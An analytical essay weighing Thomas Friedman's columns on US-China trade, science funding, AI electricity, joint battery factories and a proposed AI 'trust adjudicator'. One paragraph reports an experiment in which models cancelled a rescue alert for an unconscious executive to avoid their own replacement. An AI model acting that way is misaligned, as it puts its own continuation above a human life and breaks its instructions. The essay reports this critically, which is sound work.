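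### Does Beijing need American customers?

Friedman's argument about leverage assumes that China needs American buyers. He says Chinese families are still saving heavily after the housing crash, so factories have to sell abroad. The pattern has continued. The Straits Times reported that car sales within China had fallen for twelve months in a row by October 2026, while car exports kept growing.

Baker thinks Friedman is badly wrong about this. Prices in China are falling, which means the country can produce more than people are buying. China borrows and spends in its own currency, so the government could run larger deficits and give people money to spend by improving pensions or health care, or by sending everyone a cheque. Such deficits are dangerous when they push up prices, but China has the opposite problem. Baker says that if Xi dislikes the idea, the problem is his ideology rather than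 the economy.

Pei partly answers this by saying that Chinese government debt, which he puts at 88% of GDP in 2024, left Beijing with limited resources. But the United States and Japan both have higher debt, and Pei also says that Chinese leaders were saving their money for worse times, so they seem to have held back more by choice than by necessity.

Rough arithmetic also supports Baker. China's surplus with the United States was about $33 billion in October 2026, or about $400 billion at an annual rate. By Pei's figures, one percentage point of Chinese GDP is about $190 billion, so Beijing could replace its net sales to Americans by widening its budget deficit by around two points of GDP. It widened the deficit by one point in 2025.

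Money is not the only obstacle, though. A plant that makes cars for export can't easily switch to caring for the elderly, and Friedman is right that China would need more nurses and fewer car engineers. Chinese leaders have also promised for two decades to shift the economy towards consumers and haven't done it. So Baker is right that China could manage without American buyers, given a few years and a different policy. Under its current policy, China badly needs foreign buyers, and Americans still account for about a third of its surplus. Friedman is wrong to treat this dependence as fixed. Xi could reduce it whenever he chose to, and China can send people money much faster than the United States can build a rare earth refinery.

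### Scientists and students

Friedman's third charge is that Trump, while putting up tariffs, was gutting the scientific institutions that American industry depends on and frightening away foreign students. Friedman repeatedly heard in China that parents no longer thought it wise to send their children to American universities, because the authorities might arrest them arbitrarily. He notes that Steve Jobs's Syrian father came to Wisconsin in the 1950s to take a doctorate, and imagines someone like him choosing Canada or Europe today.

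The columns offer thin evidence that Trump's policies weaken the United States. Friedman notes that China leads the Nature Index, a count of papers in leading journals, in chemistry, physical sciences and environmental sciences. But China took the lead before Trump's cuts could have had any effect. Baker cites a poll in which 75% of scientists said they were considering leaving the United States, but many of them may stay because they have families, mortgages and laboratories.

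Later figures give the charge more support, though less than Friedman's language would suggest. In a survey of more than 800 American colleges, the number of new foreign students fell by 17% in autumn 2025. The total number of foreign students fell by only about 1%, because most of those already enrolled stayed, but it will keep falling if new classes remain small. Congress did much of what Friedman had hoped a few Republicans would do about research money. The administration asked it to cut the National Science Foundation's 2026 budget by more than half, but Congress cut it by about 3%. That did not restore the thousands of grants the administration had already cancelled in 2025.

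American leadership in AI at the end of 2026 doesn't show whether Trump's policies weaken the United States, because the people who built the leading American models mostly trained years ago, when the country was more welcoming. A student who went to Toronto instead of Stanford in 2025 would probably not have founded a company until the 2030s, so any damage could be large but not yet visible.

### Electricity for AI

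Friedman's last charge is against the budget law of July 2025, which cut tax credits for solar and wind power. He bases his case on how long each kind of power plant takes to build. A developer in Texas can put up a solar farm with batteries in 18 months. A company that orders a gas turbine will be lucky to have it running by 2030, because manufacturers have so many orders, and a nuclear plant can take ten years.

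He backs this up by comparing how much electricity China and the United States generate. In 2000 China generated about 1,300 terawatt hours and the United States about 3,800. By 2025 China was generating over 10,000, almost eight times as much as in 2000, while the United States was generating about 4,300, an increase of 13%.

The totals don't account for population. The United States' 4,300 terawatt hours come to about 12,600 kilowatt hours for each of some 340 million Americans, while China's 10,000 terawatt hours come to about 7,100 for each of its 1.4 billion people. On these figures, Americans still have almost 80% more electricity per person. Heimer and Rapp (2025), in *These charts show how China is pulling ahead of the U.S*, put the gap in consumption at 97%.

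For AI, however, Friedman is right to look at growth. Americans already use their 12,600 kilowatt hours for air conditioning, offices and other purposes, so new data centres need additional power, which China has 25 years of experience in adding.

Some of his other numbers make solar power's contribution look larger than it is. He says solar and batteries made up 81% of the generating capacity added in the United States in 2024. Capacity is the most a plant can deliver at its peak. A solar farm averages about a quarter of that over a year, and a battery only stores electricity generated elsewhere. Solar's share of the new electricity was therefore a good deal smaller.

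Friedman also cites a forecast by Energy Innovation, a research firm, that the law will raise wholesale power prices by about 50% by 2035, or roughly 4% a year. Household bills would rise by a smaller percentage, because they also cover power lines and other costs outside the wholesale price. The same firm expects consumers to pay $16 billion more for energy by 2030, which is about $120 per household even if it all falls in one year. People would notice that increase, but it wouldn't cripple the economy.

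The law has not stopped construction so far. At the start of 2026, American developers planned to add about 86 gigawatts of capacity that year, which would be a record, and nearly four-fifths of it was solar and batteries. But the boom partly reflects a deadline. Many developers were hurrying because a solar or wind project could still get the old credits if work began by early July 2026, so any slump would come towards the end of the decade.

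Heimer and Rapp point out that the big technology companies can afford wind and solar farms without tax breaks. They expect slower building and higher prices for everyone else, as households compete with data centres for the same power. If they are right, the law will hurt American families more than American AI. China has plenty of electricity and too few advanced chips. It can use some of that power to run its own less efficient chips, but Chinese developers' delays in late 2026 came from the chip shortage and American efforts to stop distillation.

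## Friedman's proposals: shared factories and an agreement on AI

Friedman thinks the United States needs to get better at manufacturing, and he wants Chinese companies to help. In April 2025 he called the plan "Made in America, by American workers, in partnership with Chinese technology, capital and experts". A Chinese company could license its best manufacturing methods to an American firm, or the two could each own half of a new factory. Washington could keep tariffs on goods shipped from China, which would give Chinese companies a reason to manufacture in the United States. A joint venture would also have to buy a rising share of its parts locally. Otherwise it could keep assembling imported parts, and American suppliers would not learn from it.

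### China's old policy in reverse

Friedman describes this as the reverse of what China did in the 1990s. Foreign carmakers could then own no more than half of a car factory in China. Rules issued in 1994 also required them to use at least 40% Chinese parts, and lowered their duties on imported parts as that share rose. Volkswagen and General Motors accepted such terms because they wanted Chinese customers. Jim McGregor told Friedman that foreign companies now tell Chinese companies that want to get into Europe to form joint ventures with them and bring their technology.

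The policy had mixed results in China. The joint ventures trained engineers and gave work to many parts suppliers. But the state-owned partners could rely on profits from Volkswagens and Buicks, and most were slow to make good cars of their own. BYD, which began as a maker of phone batteries, overtook them without depending on a foreign partner. Friedman's condition about local parts therefore looks more important than the equal split of ownership.

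Ford's battery plant in Marshall, Michigan, is an example of the licence version. Ford announced it in February 2023 as a $3.5 billion project with 2,500 jobs, and cut it that November to about 1,700 jobs. A Ford subsidiary owns the plant and employs the workers. The Chinese company CATL, the world's largest maker of electric-car batteries, licenses its know-how for lithium iron phosphate (LFP) cells to Ford and helps set up production. These cells are cheap because they need no nickel or cobalt, and Chinese companies make nearly all of them. The deal gives Ford a product that it would have needed years to develop alone, and lets CATL earn money in a country where it could hardly open a factory under its own name.

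The first objection was security. Glenn Youngkin, then governor of Virginia, had already rejected the project for his state, calling it a front for the Chinese Communist Party. In January 2025 the Pentagon put CATL on its list of Chinese military companies, though CATL denies any military activity. The licence reduces this worry because CATL owns none of the plant. Battery cells can't transmit anything, but the electronics that manage a finished battery can, particularly in large batteries connected to the power grid, so the risk depends partly on who writes their software.

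Dependence is harder to avoid. If Ford's engineers learn only to run CATL's process, Ford will have to go back to CATL for the next generation of cells. Beijing can also block the transfer of know-how. In July 2025 it began requiring a government licence to export some LFP technology, the kind of knowledge Friedman wants Chinese companies to share. China in the 1990s could choose among German, American, Japanese and Korean partners, whereas the United States would often be buying from companies that all answer to one government, which has already used its control of rare earths to put pressure on other countries.

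American tax law is a bigger obstacle to the 50-50 version. Battery makers can claim a federal credit of $35 for each kilowatt hour of cells they produce in the United States, which comes to $700 million a year for a plant making 20 gigawatt hours. The budget law of July 2025, which Friedman attacked for what it did to solar power, denies the credit to any company that is at least 25% owned by a single Chinese firm, which rules out a 50-50 venture. The law also treats new technology licences from Chinese firms as foreign control. Ford's older licence was exempt, but Bill Ford, the company's chairman, had warned in May that losing the credit would endanger the plant.

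The Chinese company Gotion fared worse with a $2.4 billion battery plant it planned to own near Big Rapids, Michigan. Local voters removed township officials who had supported the plant, and in autumn 2025 the state declared the project abandoned. In Texas, a bill that Friedman had called "just stupid" became law in June 2025, restricting Chinese ownership of property.

Bringing in foreign experts may also be difficult. In September 2025 immigration agents raided a battery plant that Hyundai and LG were building in Georgia as a 50-50 venture, and detained 475 people, most of them South Koreans. South Korea is a U.S. ally, so Chinese engineers would probably be treated no better.

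A shared factory also needs customers. In December 2025 Ford announced charges of $19.5 billion, mostly from cutting back on electric vehicles, and said the Marshall plant would make cells for home energy storage as well as for a new electric pickup.

Europe has gone further with Friedman's idea. CATL and the carmaker Stellantis each own half of a €4.1 billion battery plant in Zaragoza, Spain, where construction began in November 2025. CATL planned to bring about 2,000 workers from China to build and equip it, so even a successful joint venture may give local people few of the early jobs. In March 2026 the European Commission proposed a law on large investments from any country that dominates an industry such as batteries. At least half the workers would have to be European, and investors would have to meet other conditions from a list that includes shared ownership, technology transfer and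 local parts. These rules are close to what Friedman wants for the United States.

### Soybeans for soy sauce

Friedman's second proposal is an agreement on AI, which he argues is needed for trade. In the March 2025 column that the Oman Observer reprinted, he predicts that AI will be in everything digital and connected, including cars, toasters and medical implants. Because such products collect data and act on it, he expects each to raise the fears that TikTok raised, and the United States and China to stop buying them from each other unless they share standards. He told Chinese economists in Beijing about a nightmare in which it was 2030 and America could sell China only soybeans, while China could sell America only soy sauce. He believes the two countries must write the standards because they lead in AI, and that other countries would have to comply to trade with them.

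In *The one danger that should unite the US and China*, Friedman asks readers to imagine they have broken a hip. The best replacement in the world is Chinese, and its AI constantly learns how the patient moves and uses this to adjust the joint. Friedman wouldn't accept the implant unless the US and China had agreed to build a common ethical system into every AI device.

The hip is a good example because it would collect data, as TikTok does, and a malicious update could also injure the patient. Trump demanded in 2020 that TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, sell the app because it collected Americans' data, which Beijing might use to influence them. Both governments already act on similar fears. China has kept Teslas away from some military sites since 2021 because the cars have cameras, and the United States has restricted Chinese software in cars.

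But trade wouldn't necessarily shrink to soybeans and soy sauce, because a product made with AI doesn't necessarily contain AI. A shirt or a steel pipe from a factory full of robots sends nothing back to China.

Countries can also deal with a suspect product by controlling it locally, as the United States eventually did with TikTok. In January 2026 a new joint venture took over the app's American business. ByteDance kept just under 20%, and the American software company Oracle became responsible for protecting users' data and checking the software. The settlement took more than five years and many people still distrust it, but it didn't require Washington and Beijing to agree on ethics. A regulator could treat the hip similarly by keeping patients' data in the United States and testing every update before hospitals install it, and any importing country can make such rules by itself.

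Friedman is more convincing when he says that the two AI powers must act together against dangers that import bans can't keep out. If a freely available model helps criminals break into power stations, neither a ban on Chinese artificial hips nor rules that only one of the two countries follows will protect anyone. Friedman uses "trust" for both problems, but making an artificial hip safe to buy is quite different from keeping powerful AI away from terrorists.

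### The trust adjudicator

Craig Mundie supplied most of the plan. He left Microsoft in 2014 and later wrote *Genesis*, a book about AI, with Henry Kissinger and Eric Schmidt. According to Friedman, Mundie's first principle is that only AI can regulate AI, because people are too slow to supervise it. His second is that every AI system the two countries build should contain the trust adjudicator, which would judge both people's commands and the machine's own decisions. It would rely first on each country's written laws and, where no law applied, on widely shared beliefs such as honesty and respect for human life, which Mundie calls "doxa", a Greek word.

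The third principle is to negotiate all this the way the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over nuclear weapons. One working group would develop the technology, a second would develop the laws, and a third would handle diplomacy and bring in other countries.

Mundie and some colleagues have tried a small part of the idea. They used 200 fables from two countries to teach a large language model some simple moral reasoning, much as parents teach children with stories. Friedman writes that the experiment "showed promise", but he doesn't name the countries or the model, or say what the model did better afterwards. To judge the result, a reader would need to know how the model handled new situations and whether it would have done just as well without the 200 fables, since large models have already been trained on Aesop.

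Another experiment in the same column suggests that the main problem is AI models breaking rules they understand, rather than ignorance of morals. Researchers working with Anthropic put models in a fictional emergency, in which an executive who planned to replace them lay unconscious in a dangerously hot server room with little oxygen. The models could cancel the rescue alert, but their instructions allowed this only for false alarms. More than half cancelled it anyway and explained that this would prevent their replacement. Friedman offers this as a reason to control AI, but it is also a reason to doubt an AI referee, which might break the rules in the same way.

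Someone would have to verify the adjudicator, and Friedman doesn't say who. An American hospital would need to know that the Chinese hip contained the agreed version, that the rest of the software couldn't bypass it, and that later updates wouldn't change it. Inspectors would have to examine code that companies keep secret and that governments wouldn't want a rival's spies to see. If China certified its own hips instead, the patient would still have to trust China. Verification is even harder for open-weight models, where China leads, because anyone who downloads one can retrain it or run it without the adjudicator.

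Friedman also says too little about conflicting laws. He wants AI to obey the rules of the country where people use it, and points out that every country forbids theft, murder and fraud. But Chinese law also punishes criticism that American law protects. An adjudicator that enforced local law in every phone and toaster in China would be a powerful tool for censorship, and American companies would have to install it in the products they sold there. In the case of the hip, American law might require the maker to keep a patient's data private while Chinese law required it to give the data to the intelligence services, and shared beliefs about honesty don't settle which government the company should obey.

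Friedman made the comparison with arms control without reservation in March, but by September he doubted part of it. He called AI "a completely different story" because only a few governments owned nuclear weapons, whereas private companies build AI and almost anyone can use it. He also conceded that a shared system of trust "may be impossible".

An agreement on AI programs would also be harder to verify than a missile treaty, because satellites can photograph missile silos but can't count copies of a program. The huge data centres that train frontier models are few, expensive and hard to hide, so a limit on those would resemble a missile treaty much more than a referee in every device does.

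Some critics object to how much Friedman relies on Mundie. The flyingpenguin blog post *Existential AI Threat Friedman Warns About is Craig Mundie* attacks a 2026 column whose only technical source was Mundie. It lists his commercial failures, including WebTV and Windows CE, and argues that Friedman, who calls Mundie his tutor, can't tell when Mundie is wrong. The old products are weak evidence about AI policy, but the complaint about sources is fair and also applies to the September 2025 column. That column quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, on the danger of AI, but relies on Mundie, who invented the adjudicator, to explain it. An independent engineer would probably have asked how anyone could check the adjudicator.

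According to the blog, it is also contradictory to restrict chip sales to China while seeking its cooperation. But the United States restricted technology exports to the Soviet Union while negotiating with it over missiles.

Xiao, replying from Tsinghua University in April 2025, agreed that the two countries should cooperate but proposed a more modest start. Each government should first draw red lines around the subjects on which it can't cooperate, and avoid adding more. They could then discuss less sensitive matters, such as safety policies and good practice, and gradually become more predictable to each other. Xiao had reason for caution. At the two governments' first talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, the Americans wanted to discuss safety risks and Chinese misuse, while the Chinese objected to American trade restrictions and wanted the United Nations to lead.

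### Chinese AI in American factories

Friedman admits that shared factories would take "a huge effort to rebuild trust", which he describes as almost entirely missing. His two proposals therefore conflict. If Americans shouldn't accept a Chinese hip implant before there is an agreement on AI, they should also hesitate over a car factory where Chinese software runs the robots and the cars. But Friedman is most impressed by how much AI Chinese factories use, so a joint venture without it would leave out much of what he wants Americans to learn.

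Ford's plant mostly avoids this problem because it makes battery cells and Ford runs it, but a Chinese carmaker's plant would not. In January 2026 Trump told an audience in Detroit that he would welcome Chinese carmakers if they built plants and hired Americans, which is roughly Friedman's slogan. But a rule the Commerce Department issued a year earlier bars companies under Chinese control from selling internet-connected cars in the United States from the 2027 model year, even if they build them there.

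Americans may wait a long time for shared factories if an agreement on AI has to come first. It makes more sense to start with licences for batteries and other products that contain little software, and to leave cars until there are rules on data and updates. The factories might even help with trust, since a Chinese company that had invested a lot of money in Michigan would have something to lose if it misbehaved.

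### The 2026 columns and the talks

Friedman's argument became narrower and more convincing in a May 2026 column in The New York Times. Anthropic and OpenAI had limited the release of new models because they were so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Mundie explained that the United States and China had long deterred each other from attacking power grids, because each could do the same in return. That threat doesn't deter "two guys in a cave with a laptop", who have no power grid of their own. He wanted the governments to cooperate "if only on this narrow issue". They would only need to want the same criminals stopped, and could do this without trusting each other's products.

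Friedman also wanted the two governments to work with seven companies, which he called the "I7": Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and ByteDance. The list already looked dated by July, when a company not on it, Moonshot, released Kimi K3. Any agreement that names companies would need frequent revision.

Friedman returned to the subject before Xi's September visit to Washington. *It's time to cry wolf over AI* (Friedman, 2026) opens with Trump's 2020 prediction that the coronavirus would miraculously go away by April. The Argentine newspaper La Nación ran the column as *Controlar la IA es ahora más importante que la rivalidad* (2026) ("Controlling AI is now more important than the rivalry") and summarised it as a call for Trump and Xi to cooperate before a crisis forces them to, by which time it may be too late.

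In November Friedman argued in the Emirati newspaper Al-Ittihad that the United States and China have the ability and the duty to manage AI together and keep it under human control. He wrote that Chinese police had increased their cooperation with American counterparts against cybercrime, fraud and money laundering. He had asked for this kind of limited cooperation in May. In another reprint that month, *El gran cambio que se viene en las relaciones USA-China* (2026), he expected both countries to grasp the full scale of AI in 2027.

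Other writers also think the two countries can cooperate without much trust. Greminger (2026), in *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*, argues that a shared sense of threat may be enough, as it was when governments with very different views agreed to protect the ozone layer. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, calls trust unrealistic. She wants each government to see what the other fears about AI and how it is responding, so that neither assumes the worst and races ahead.

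Thorbecke also reports Beijing's worry that Washington will use safety talks to hold China back, as it has used national security to justify export controls. Mundie told Friedman that the Chinese often seemed more worried about AI's dangers than many Americans in industry and government. Thorbecke's figures only partly support Mundie's view. Chinese researchers were publishing about 60% more papers a month on frontier AI safety in April 2026 than in June 2025, but only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety test results with any release in the past year.

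Xiao recalls that Xi and President Biden agreed in Lima in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. Official talks on AI safety had stopped by then and didn't resume for two years. At the Washington summit in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, which reported no major breakthroughs. They also established a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical announcements from the two governments, except that the American one uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". The next exchange was due in November.

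On 19 November Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The clearest promise was about weapons. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that humans should always be involved in any military decision that AI makes, as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But he also described the agreement as covering only "major" military operations. A drone that picks its own target in a skirmish would violate the broader promise but might not violate the narrower one. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the promise will work.

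Xiao had advised the governments to begin with less sensitive subjects, yet their most specific promises are about nuclear weapons and military AI. Perhaps these were easier because each government could make promises about its own forces without letting the other inspect anything. An adjudicator in civilian products would need inspection from the start, and the governments have announced nothing of the kind. Washington tightened its chip restrictions the week of the Shenzhen meeting. AsiaOne reports that Bessent said after the trip that American companies had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.
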